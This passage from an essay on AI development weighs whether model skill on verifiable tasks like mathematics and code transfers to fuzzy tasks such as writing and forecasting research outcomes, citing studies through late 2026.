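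Bowkis and colleagues reply that good performance on fuzzy tasks is weak evidence of this kind of transfer. For example, models write well, but people can recognise good writing even though nobody can define it precisely. Developers can therefore train models on human feedback about writing, which explains the skill without any transfer from mathematics or code. But human feedback would mislead an agent on tasks that people judge badly.

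A developer could test the two explanations by training one copy of a model further on verifiable tasks only and seeing whether its writing improved. Even a clear improvement would leave the more important question open, because people could still judge the writing. Tests on completed research are more relevant, and so far they give some support to both sides. In 2025, leading models with only general training were close to chance at predicting which research ideas would work, while training on that task helped greatly. By late 2026, Kanke's models could forecast their own experiments better than the base rate without special training, as Amodei would expect. But those forecasts concerned measurable results, and frontier models still did poorly at predicting misalignment.
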